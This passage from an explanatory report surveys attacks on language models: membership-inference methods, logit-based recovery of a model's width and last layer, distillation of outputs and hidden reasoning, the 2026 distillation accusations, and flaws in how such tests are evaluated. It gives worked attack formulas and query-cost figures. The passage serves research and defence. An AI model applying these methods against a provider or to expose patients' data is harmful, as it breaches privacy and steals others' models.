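Here $f$ measures confidence and is higher for better-predicted text, $\phi$ ranges over the reference models, and $\gamma$ is a threshold the attacker sets. With four reference models, RMIA reached an AUC of 0.643 against LiRA's 0.594. With 16 they were about level, and with 64 LiRA led by 0.678 to 0.658. Someone testing the clinic's chatbot with a dozen reference models might therefore do better with RMIA, though this comparison used pre-trained models rather than fine-tuned ones. RMIA also needs a large population of other texts, because with 10,000 of them it can't usefully measure a false positive rate below 1 in 10,000.

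### Which texts are most exposed, and whether the model can recite them

Hayes and colleagues found that longer texts, texts with distinctive words, and texts seen late in training were easier to detect. But results for individual texts were unstable. Across 64 target models trained on different random halves of the pool, the average probability of correctly identifying a member was 0.54, and for a typical text it had a standard deviation of 0.14 between models. Changing only the random order of the training data could also change whether a text was identified as a member. One result near the threshold therefore doesn't prove whether a particular text was in the training data.

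The researchers then took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members of a 140-million-parameter model's training data. Of these, 713 were members, so even the attack's most confident predictions were wrong 29% of the time. For each text, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and measured the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. An attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting the easiest member.

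Hayes and colleagues conclude that success at membership inference did not correlate with verbatim extraction. None of the texts was practically extractable, so the test is good evidence that a model can reveal a text's membership without being able to reproduce the text. It can't show whether texts that a model does reproduce are also easy to detect. For the clinic, this means that a chatbot that never repeats a patient's letter may still reveal that the letter was in its training data.

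### Why fine-tuned models leak more

The clinic's chatbot is more exposed than the one-epoch models because fine-tuning datasets are small and developers often train on them for several epochs. In one experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the attack's AUC against a 140-million-parameter model trained on about 524,000 texts rose from 0.604 after one epoch to 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and nearly 1 after 13. Fine-tuning also comes last, so little later training weakens its effect on the model. And the attacker often has an excellent reference model, because many firms fine-tune a base model that anyone can download.

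Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) use the base model in this way in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, for three epochs on 10,000 synthetic lessons in the style of Khan Academy, then subtracted the fine-tuned model's loss from the base model's for every token. On average, fine-tuning lowered the loss by 0.393 for members and 0.331 for non-members, a small difference that a few extreme tokens could easily obscure. Fine-tuning makes a subject's technical terms much easier to predict, but in members and non-members alike. The two groups differed most clearly on tokens that fine-tuning had made harder to predict, where the loss rose less for members.

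Their attack therefore counts how often the fine-tuned model does better, and ignores by how much. It slides a window of $w$ tokens along the text and computes the share of positions where the base model's total loss, $\ell^R$, exceeds the fine-tuned model's, $\ell^T$:

$$T(w) = \frac{1}{n-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-w+1} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1} \ell^R_j > \sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1} \ell^T_j\right]$$

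The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The final score averages $T(w)$ over ten window sizes from 2 to 40 tokens, most of them small.

An example shows why counting helps. Suppose an unseen letter includes "metformin", a diabetes drug, and the improvements on its tokens are −0.1, −0.2, 6.0, −0.1, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. A member has improvements of 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The average is 0.74 for the unseen letter and 0.14 for the member, so averaging makes the unseen letter look more like a member. With windows of two tokens, the fine-tuned model does better in only two of six windows for the unseen letter, but in all six for the member.

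On the synthetic lessons, the scores compared as follows:

| Score | AUC | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.568 | 1.7% |
| Loss over compressed length | 0.583 | 1.9% |
| Comparison with a lower-case copy | 0.586 | 1.3% |
| Min-K% | 0.595 | 2.4% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.596 | 2.2% |
| Difference from base model's loss | 0.692 | 4.5% |
| Ratio to base model's loss | 0.703 | 3.7% |
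| Window-based comparison | 0.837 | 14.6% |

At a 1% false positive rate, random guessing would find 1% of members. No score computed without a reference model does much better, so a tester who has the base model should use it as the reference. The window method averaged an AUC of about 0.83 over eleven datasets (the paper gives both 0.839 and 0.826), compared with 0.754 for the strongest earlier attack.

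Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to traces of training being concentrated in short stretches of text. Their measurements only partly support this, because they found the extreme tokens scattered almost at random. Counting wins and losses seems to matter more. Replacing the counts with a method that used the size of each difference lowered the AUC from 0.837 to 0.705, while using only the best single window size barely lowered it.

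The choice of target, reference and text all affected the result:

- **Model:** the attack was close to guessing on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. On GPT-J-6B, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, it reached an AUC of 0.961 and caught 56.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate.
- **Reference:** against Pythia-2.8B, replacing the correct base model with a smaller Pythia model lowered the AUC to 0.774. Using GPT-J-6B as the reference lowered it to 0.673, slightly below the simple ratio.
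- **Length:** cutting the texts from 512 tokens to 64 lowered the AUC from 0.833 to 0.606.

A fine-tuned model of several billion parameters is therefore a serious privacy risk if attackers can get its per-token losses and download its base model. The clinic's API gives the investigator those losses, and common software for running open models, such as vLLM, can also return them. Providers can block this attack by hiding log-probabilities, but that doesn't stop every form of membership inference.

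### Attacks that see only generated text

When a service returns only text, the attacker can check whether the target tends to complete a document in its original words. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, give the target the opening of a text, sample several continuations and measure how much of the real ending they reproduce. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. The coverage of the real ending $y$ by a continuation $o$ is

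$$\mathrm{Cov}_L(o, y) = \frac{\text{number of tokens in } y \text{ that lie in a run of at least } L \text{ tokens also found in } o}{\text{number of tokens in } y}$$

Suppose the applicant's letter ends "and I wake three times a night to drink water", and the investigator counts runs of at least four words. A continuation that includes "I wake three times a night" covers six of the ten words, so it scores 0.6. One that begins "and I have lost weight" shares only a two-word run and scores 0. The investigator then combines the scores by taking their mean, median, minimum or maximum. The maximum is attractive because a model will rarely reproduce a long run from a text it wasn't trained on, unless the text is full of standard phrases.

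Hallinan and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-3.5 with excerpts from Wikipedia and obtained AUCs of 0.62 to 0.64. An earlier text-only method, in which the model picks the original passage from among paraphrases, reached 0.54 to 0.55. However, the members and non-members differed in date, which can inflate such results. The team also tuned the attack's settings on a small labelled sample, which a novelist testing one book would not have. Generating more continuations generally improved the attack, so an attacker can gain accuracy by making more queries.

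The attack worked less well on newer models such as GPT-4o, which Hallinan and colleagues interpret as a sign of better privacy protection. Developers may instead have trained newer models not to recite documents, in which case traces of those documents might still appear in the log-probabilities.

Quizzes test for the facts in a text instead of its wording. In Chen and colleagues' Pop Quiz experiments on six fine-tuned models, the quizzes had an overall average AUC of 0.873, with model averages ranging from 0.832 on Vicuna-7b to 0.950 on GPT-4o. They averaged 0.815 on synthetic medical records, the nearest match to the clinic's data. The rival attacks averaged 0.667 overall, but they ran only on the four open models, so their gap with the quizzes also reflects the choice of models. Quizzes suit a patient's private history better than a film's rating, which a model could have learned from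 many other pages.

### Attacks that need access to the model's internals

Some attacks published in 2026 fall outside the black-box setting. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's attention weights, which determine how much the processing of each token draws on other tokens in the text. The attack measures how these weights change between layers and after edits to the text, then trains a classifier on the measurements. It reached an AUC of up to 0.996 on Llama2-13b, but the benchmark separates members from non-members by date.

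Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, change the model itself. They take one training step in reverse, which raises the loss on the candidate text:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $x$ and $y$ are a question and its answer. A classifier then uses the loss, the score for the correct token and the model's internal activity before and after the step to decide whether the pair was in the training data. The reported gains over earlier attacks are large, but some of the non-members were questions with wrong answers attached. For those pairs, the classifier might be detecting that the answer is wrong rather than that the model never trained on the pair.

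Both attacks require the model's weights, so neither works through an ordinary API. They matter for openly released models and for providers auditing their own models. The clinic could run both on its chatbot before release. If they detected patients' letters that the output-based scores missed, the clinic would know that the model held traces that current black-box attacks do not detect.

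## Copying a model from its outputs

A model thief can try to recover the target's parameters or train a new model to behave like it. Parameter recovery gives exact values, but so far only for one layer of a commercial language model. Training a new model produces an approximate copy of the whole target, and American AI companies accused Chinese laboratories of doing this in 2026.

### Why logits reveal a model's width

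A model's width, or hidden dimension, is the number $h$ of entries in the hidden state $g(p)$, which the matrix $\mathbf{W}$ turns into logits. The width is much smaller than the vocabulary size. Meta's first LLaMA models, for instance, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192.

If $\mathbf{w}_1,\dots,\mathbf{w}_h$ are the columns of $\mathbf{W}$, the logits for a prompt are

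$$\mathbf{z}(p) = \mathbf{W}\,g(p) = g_1(p)\,\mathbf{w}_1 + \dots + g_h(p)\,\mathbf{w}_h$$

Every logit vector is therefore a weighted sum of the same $h$ columns, and changing the prompt changes only the weights. A vector may have 32,000 entries, but all the vectors the model can produce lie in a space of at most $h$ dimensions, much as every point on a flat sheet of paper lies in a two-dimensional plane, however the sheet is tilted.

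To find the width, the attacker sends $n$ random prompts and places the logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{Q}$. If $\mathbf{H}$ holds the corresponding hidden states, then

$$\mathbf{Q} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{H}, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(\mathbf{Q}) \le h$$

The rank is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. At first, each new prompt raises the rank by one. Once the attacker has $h$ independent vectors, every further vector is a combination of those, so the rank stops rising. It could stop below $h$ if all the hidden states lay in a smaller space, but Carlini and colleagues consider this very unlikely with varied prompts.

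Interfaces return log-probabilities, which differ from logits by an unknown constant for each prompt. These constants could raise the rank by one, so the attacker first cancels them by subtracting each vector's average from its entries. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) worked out a very similar attack at about the same time. Their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, proves that the vectors still lie in a space of at most $h$ dimensions after this step.

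### A toy case with five tokens

Suppose a model has five tokens in its vocabulary and a width of two. An attacker sends three prompts:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\\2&0\\0&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}}_{\mathbf{W}}\;\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&1&3\\1&3&4\end{pmatrix}}_{\mathbf{H}}\;=\;\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&4&7\\1&-2&-1\\4&2&6\\1&3&4\\4&7&11\end{pmatrix}}_{\mathbf{Q}}$$

The attacker sees only $\mathbf{Q}$. Its third column is the sum of the first two (3 + 4 = 7, 1 − 2 = −1, and so on), because the third hidden state is the sum of the first two. A different third prompt would have given a different column, but still a linear combination of the first two, because the hidden states have only two dimensions.

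Nobody can spot such patterns by eye in a matrix with thousands of columns, so the attacker computes its *singular values*. These measure how far the columns extend along a set of perpendicular directions, and a value of zero means they do not extend in that direction. The singular values of $\mathbf{Q}$ are about 18.4, 3.2 and 0, and since two of them are above zero, the width is two.

Real outputs contain rounding errors, which turn the zeros into small positive numbers. If rounding changed the 7 at the top of the third column to 7.01, the last singular value would be about 0.005, still about 600 times smaller than the one before it. The attacker estimates the width by counting the singular values before the largest relative drop. But the attacker must collect more vectors than the width. With only the first two columns, both singular values would be well above zero, and the attacker couldn't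 tell whether the width was two or much larger.

The same data give the last layer in a disguised form. The first two columns of $\mathbf{Q}$ are

$$\tilde{\mathbf{W}} = \begin{pmatrix}3&4\\1&-2\\4&2\\1&3\\4&7\end{pmatrix} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{G}, \qquad \mathbf{G} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker has $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{G}$, where $\mathbf{G}$ is an unknown matrix that in this case holds the first two hidden states. Logits alone cannot identify $\mathbf{G}$, because a model with last layer $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{G}$ and hidden states $\mathbf{G}^{-1}g(p)$ gives exactly the same logits as the original. The $\mathbf{G}$ and $\mathbf{G}^{-1}$ cancel when the last layer is applied to the hidden states.

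The recovered matrix $\tilde{\mathbf{W}}$ keeps some of the structure of $\mathbf{W}$. In both matrices, the third row is the sum of the first two. But it does not preserve angles between rows. The first two rows are perpendicular in $\mathbf{W}$ but not in $\tilde{\mathbf{W}}$. The recovered matrix could therefore mislead an attacker who wanted to know which words the model treats as similar.

With real data, the attacker computes $\tilde{\mathbf{W}}$ from all the collected vectors instead of a few columns, which is more precise. Carlini and colleagues also show that an attacker could in theory narrow $\mathbf{G}$ down to a rotation or reflection, which would preserve angles and leave about $h^2/2$ unknown numbers instead of $h^2$. They have no efficient method for doing this, and for a width of 2,048, about 2 million numbers would still be unknown.

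### What the attack recovered from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the attack on six open models whose parameters they could check. On five of them, the measured width was within one of the true width. On GPT-2 Small they measured 757 instead of 768, because the model's outputs use only 757 dimensions. After they solved for the best $\mathbf{G}$, the typical error in the recovered matrices was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with about 0.02 for a random matrix.

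They then attacked five models on OpenAI's commercial service, with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under $200 | Under $2,000 (estimate) |
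| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The last three costs in the final column are estimates because the researchers chose not to publish an extraction of those layers, to protect the models. They also agreed to OpenAI's request to keep the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models secret, and deleted the data they had collected.

These prices are for the services as they were in January 2024. After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. The attack doesn't work on an interface that returns only text and accepts no token bias, although Carlini and colleagues suspect that other options, such as an unrestricted temperature setting, could also leak logits over many queries.

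The attack recovered only the last layer, not the earlier layers that turn a prompt into a hidden state and do nearly all of the computation. The rank argument depends on the last layer being a plain matrix multiplication, whereas the earlier layers are non-linear. Older attacks recovered whole networks by changing the inputs by tiny amounts and measuring the effect on the outputs, but those networks were small and of a simpler type. Language models take tokens as inputs, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer, and no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered.

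The width has some commercial value because it often correlates with a model's total number of parameters. This hardly matters for the clinic in the running example if it built its chatbot on an openly available base model, since its rival can look up the width. A tester should check for this leak mainly when the architecture is secret.

### What the second team added

Finlayson and colleagues estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, using less than $1,000 worth of queries. They published the estimate, a kind of figure that the other team had agreed to withhold.

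They also showed how to collect further outputs with fewer queries. Once an attacker has enough vectors to describe the whole space, a few logits of a new vector determine the rest. In the toy case, suppose a fourth prompt gives logits of 10 and 0 for the first two tokens. The only combination of the first two columns of $\mathbf{Q}$ that fits is twice the first plus the second, so the other three logits must be 10, 5 and 15. For a model like GPT-3.5 with a vocabulary of 100,000, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the queries needed for one complete output from about 25,000 to 800. The attacker still has to collect the initial vectors without this shortcut, at an estimated cost of $512.

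The second figure assumes that the service always gives the same answer to the same query, but OpenAI's did not. It seemed to return one of a few slightly different versions of each output at random, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. The researchers used the gap between the two most likely tokens to tell which version they had received. With four versions, the estimated number of queries needed for a complete output rises to 133,000, and the estimated cost of the initial vectors rises to $2,724.

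The space of possible logit vectors also serves as a signature of the model. If the toy model's service returned (10, 0, 10, 5, 16), the last number would be impossible, and a user would know that the output came from a different model or that the last layer had changed. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on saved versions of open models and matched outputs to the model that produced them with high accuracy. The method could help a tester catch unannounced updates that spoil a series of measurements, or show that a company was selling access to someone else's open model as its own. They therefore suggest that providers might keep the leak to build trust, while Carlini and colleagues concentrate on ways to close it, and a provider that keeps its width secret has to choose between the two.

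### How distillation works

Distillation trains the copied model, often called the *student*, on the outputs of the target, the *teacher*.

What the student learns from each answer depends on what the interface returns. Suppose the target $M$ answers the prompt $x$ with the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$. If the attacker can see the probability of every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$ at each step, the copied model $M'$ can train on

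$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V} P_M(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log P_{M'}(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the attacker sees only the text, the objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_{M'}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The second formula uses one token at each step, the one the target happened to choose, and ignores how likely the others were.

The toy model from the start, with its vocabulary of "insulin", "aspirin" and "rest", shows the difference. Suppose the copy currently gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A training step raises or lowers each of the copy's logits in proportion to the gap between the probability in the training data and the copy's own probability:

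| Token | Target's probability | Copy's probability | Push from full probabilities | Push if the target writes "insulin" | Push if it writes "aspirin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| insulin | 0.705 | 0.5 | +0.205 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| aspirin | 0.259 | 0.3 | −0.041 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| rest | 0.035 | 0.2 | −0.165 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Averaged over many sampled answers, the pushes from text equal those from full probabilities. Any single answer may push the wrong way, as "aspirin" does here for the first two tokens, so training on text reaches the same result with more noise. An attacker would need about 2,800 samples to estimate the 3.5% probability of "rest" to within a tenth of its value, but only one query if the model returns full probabilities.

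In practice the attacker does not need thousands of answers to every question, because the student generalizes from one question to similar ones. Text is also easier to use than probabilities, because any model can train on it. To train directly on probabilities, the attacker needs both models to divide text into the same tokens, or has to translate between their vocabularies.

Another method has the student write the answers and the teacher assess them. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, describes this approach, which trains the student to reduce the *reverse KL divergence*:

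$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M'}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_{M'}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M'}$ means an average over answers the student generates. A token adds to the penalty if the student assigns it a higher probability than the teacher does. The student gets feedback on every token, including those that follow its own mistakes, and the teacher's answers might never contain those mistakes.

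To use this method on someone else's model, an attacker needs the target's log-probabilities for text the attacker supplies. The insurance investigator needs the same thing to compute the loss of the applicant's letter. A provider that stops returning these values therefore hinders both this form of distillation and the strongest membership tests, although ordinary distillation from text still works.

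An attacker who can't get log-probabilities can ask the target to mark the student's answers in words or numbers. The attacker can then use the marks as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that score well. A mark is less informative than log-probabilities because it rates the whole answer rather than each token, but any chat service can provide one.

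### Why reasoning teaches more than answers

Suppose the rival firm asks the clinic's chatbot how much insulin a patient needs before a meal. The meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate, and the patient takes one unit of insulin for every 10 grams. The patient's blood sugar is 12, the target is 6, and one unit lowers it by 2. The chatbot answers "9 units".

A student model trained only on this answer could learn many wrong rules that fit it, such as taking three-quarters of the blood sugar reading. If the chatbot also shows its working, the training text includes the steps that the meal needs 60 ÷ 10 = 6 units and the high reading needs (12 − 6) ÷ 2 = 3 more. Each step is easy to predict from the one before it, and the same steps work for patients with other numbers. With enough examples, the student might work out the rule from answers alone, but with the reasoning it doesn't have to.

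This is why the Frontier Model Forum calls a model's chain of thought, the steps it writes on the way to an answer, a prime target. Providers of the leading models usually show users at most a summary of these steps. OpenAI calls the full version *protected reasoning*.

When a model's original reasoning is hidden, attackers can ask it for a new explanation. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The explanation may differ from the model's original steps, but it can still be useful training data if its steps are sound. An attacker can also train a separate model to write plausible reasoning for answers the attacker has collected. Hiding the original reasoning makes it harder to copy, but attackers can still get some of its value.

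A fairly small set of outputs can be enough to improve a particular skill. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a base model on tens of thousands of samples distilled from OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and report superior performance on hard mathematics. They published the work as a criticism of the field, because they thought laboratories were relying on undisclosed distillation. Their result concerns a narrow skill with checkable answers. A student model trained on general conversation may pick up the target's style without its ability, so a tester has to measure the two separately.

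### OpenAI's experiment on exact reasoning traces

In an internal study, OpenAI tested how much more a student model learns in cybersecurity from a model's exact reasoning than from what ordinary users can see. It described the study on 20 November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

Every training run started from the same pre-trained student. One group of students learned from what users normally see: the teacher's final responses, summaries of its reasoning, and its interactions with tools. The other group had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the tasks were in programming and defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI wanted to know whether these harmless tasks could also teach a student skills that help in attacks.

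After supervised fine-tuning, the students with the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI then trained the students further with reinforcement learning. OKdiario reports that the exact-trace student then stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested, and that the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says less precisely that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets", meaning when a model may use more computing to answer a question.

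A possible explanation is that a student trained on exact traces learns to reason at length, which helps only when the length limit lets it finish. Training on summaries may teach a shorter style that works better when the limit is tight. The reported results do not establish this explanation.

OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities, but the results support only a limited version of that claim. Neither press account gives the size of the gap, and the comparison measures only what exact traces add to an already rich set of visible outputs, not how much the student gained from those outputs. If reinforcement learning removes the advantage of exact traces at ordinary budgets, an attacker with enough compute for that training may lose little by having only the summaries. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and outsiders would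 need the benchmark scores and budgets to check it.

Model stealing can also harm third parties, which is the concern with cyber capabilities. A student model's training data may contain thousands of coding answers and no refusals, so the model can acquire the skill without learning when to refuse. Anthropic makes the same argument about biological weapons. Similarly, the rival that copies the clinic's chatbot might get a model that gives dosage advice without the clinic's warnings, which would put the rival's patients at risk.

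### The campaigns that American companies reported in 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the US House of Representatives committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The company accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI also said that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting chains of thought, and now generate synthetic data, clean it on a large scale, and then train a model to prefer better answers.

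In the same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google said it had seen attempts by companies and researchers around the world, not only in China, according to Rambler's *Что такое дистилляция и почему ее боятся ИИ-гиганты*, a Russian account of the report.

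Anthropic published the most detailed accusation on 23 February. By its own count, the three laboratories it named made the following use of Claude:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the requests sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks; marks for answers, for use in reinforcement learning; politically sensitive questions reworked to satisfy censors |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with tools; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; interpreting images; later, Claude's reasoning |
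| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by autonomous agents; choosing and coordinating tools |

DeepSeek's figure is several times the size of the collection that Huang and colleagues used, though much smaller than MiniMax's. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to what a laboratory gained, because an exchange that produces a long solution is more useful than a short greeting. Anthropic did not say how much text each campaign obtained.

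Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the firm's public product plans, and says it caught that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution or the counts. Even if both are right, they do not establish how much of the collected material went into a finished model or what difference it made.

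In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the original three firms in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that the six firms had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the firms' development strategy.

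At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts in July to obtain protected reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* summarizes the details. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, peaking on 24 and 25 July, and said that people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign. It was not sure that all the users belonged to one group. It also said that the attempts were "not necessarily successful", so the count does not show how many reasoning traces were stolen.

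In early July, independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from services run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and reported the flaw. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks after the companies had acknowledged the report. Their work confirms that the kind of theft OpenAI described was possible at the time, but not who was behind any campaign.

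### How the accused replied, and what remains in dispute

Moonshot denied in July that it had used distillation to make its Kimi K3 model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's February letter when Rambler published its account.

China's government publicly rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). It was more conciliatory in private. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, describes a July meeting in Chengdu between officials of the two countries. An American official said the Chinese side defended distillation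 as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

The dispute is partly legal. The Straits Times notes that distillation is not illegal, and Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, describes the breach the American companies alleged as contractual. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the laboratories of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's own post alleges only breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. American officials have said that some campaigns may amount to intellectual property theft, but a court might disagree even if the copying took place.

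Critics also object that the accusers built their own models from other people's work. Computer Weekly cites widespread accusations that American developers trained on data without permission, and Tom's Hardware mentions pirated books and articles copied from the web. This objection weakens the companies' moral complaint, since it is hard to condemn unauthorised training only when one is the victim. It does not rebut their factual claims or address the concern about copied models that lack safeguards.

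A novelist who suspects that a company trained on her book has much the same grievance as a provider whose rival trained on its outputs, but they have very different means of proving it. The provider has a record of every request and answer, and can look for patterns across thousands of accounts. The novelist has only her book and what the company's interface returns, so she depends on a membership test that may do only slightly better than guessing.

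The largest factual disagreement is over how much distillation explains why Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. The American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic takes a position between these, saying the advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

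Reuters found firmer evidence that the practice is common, in more than 300 papers, patents, company records and government documents. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. In 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then training a smaller model on the plans. Because the researchers described these projects themselves, attribution is not in doubt. But the projects improved particular skills in existing models and do not show that distillation produced any laboratory's leading model.

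To settle the question, someone would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the results. Only the laboratories have the data and training recipes to do that. Outsiders can compare a suspected copy with the target, but their answers may match because one was trained on the other's outputs, because both were trained on the same public text, or because both are correct.

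## Checking whether an attack has worked

A rival firm that has copied a clinic's chatbot can check the copy by putting 500 new questions to both and comparing the answers. An insurance investigator who uses membership inference to find out whether an applicant's letter was in the chatbot's training data can't check the result, because only the clinic knows the answer. The investigator can get a score for the letter from the chatbot's outputs, but has to rely on error rates measured on other records, and those rates can be badly wrong for this letter.

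### What a flag is worth

Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, and someone runs it on 10,000 candidate texts. The share of flags that are correct depends on how many of the candidates are members:

| Members among the 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 10 | 99 | About 9% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 500 | 50 | About 91% |

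Both rows show the same attack. Researchers usually test on equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the second row. An attacker searching a large pile of letters for a few patients faces the situation in the first row.

The general rule is

$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{wrong flags}} = \frac{\text{members}}{\text{non-members}} \times \frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

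Testers should report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. How far an attacker can trust a flag depends on the ratio of these two rates at the threshold the attacker uses, whereas AUC averages over every threshold, including ones that would flag a third of all non-members. If 1% of candidates are members and the attacker wants 90% of flags to be correct, the true positive rate has to be 891 times the false positive rate. An attack that catches 10% of members would therefore need a false positive rate of about 0.011%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a tester would have to run the attack on about 27,000 known non-members without a single false flag, and few published tests use nearly that many.

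Even a well-measured rate is an average over many records, so it guarantees nothing about any single inference, as *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) points out. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds a step to existing attacks that limits the expected share of flags that are wrong. In the table, that share is about 91% in the first row and 9% in the second.

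### Tests that detected the date

To measure either rate, a tester needs texts whose membership is known. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so researchers have often sorted texts by date instead. They assumed that older texts from a source the model had probably trained on were members, and that texts published after its training data ended were non-members.

WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark for membership inference, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tests whether the two groups can be separated without querying any model. One method extracts the dates in each text and labels the text a member if the latest date is before 2023. At a false positive rate of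 5%, this method identifies 52.3% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. A classifier based only on which words each text contains identifies 94.7%.

Simple guessing rules beat the best reported attack on all eight datasets examined, though sometimes narrowly. On one set of scientific papers, the rule was to guess that a paper was a member if everything it cited dated from before 2022. That rule caught 10.6% of members with no false positives, while the best attack caught 5.9% at a false positive rate of 1%. Narrowing the gap between members and non-members to one month left a smaller difference, but papers from March 2023 were still about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or the template name for a conference with a deadline that month.

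If a blind classifier succeeds on a benchmark, the benchmark cannot show whether an attack detects membership or just the date, though the attack may still detect membership. AttenMIA's results came from a benchmark split by date, so they need to be checked against a blind classifier before anyone relies on them.

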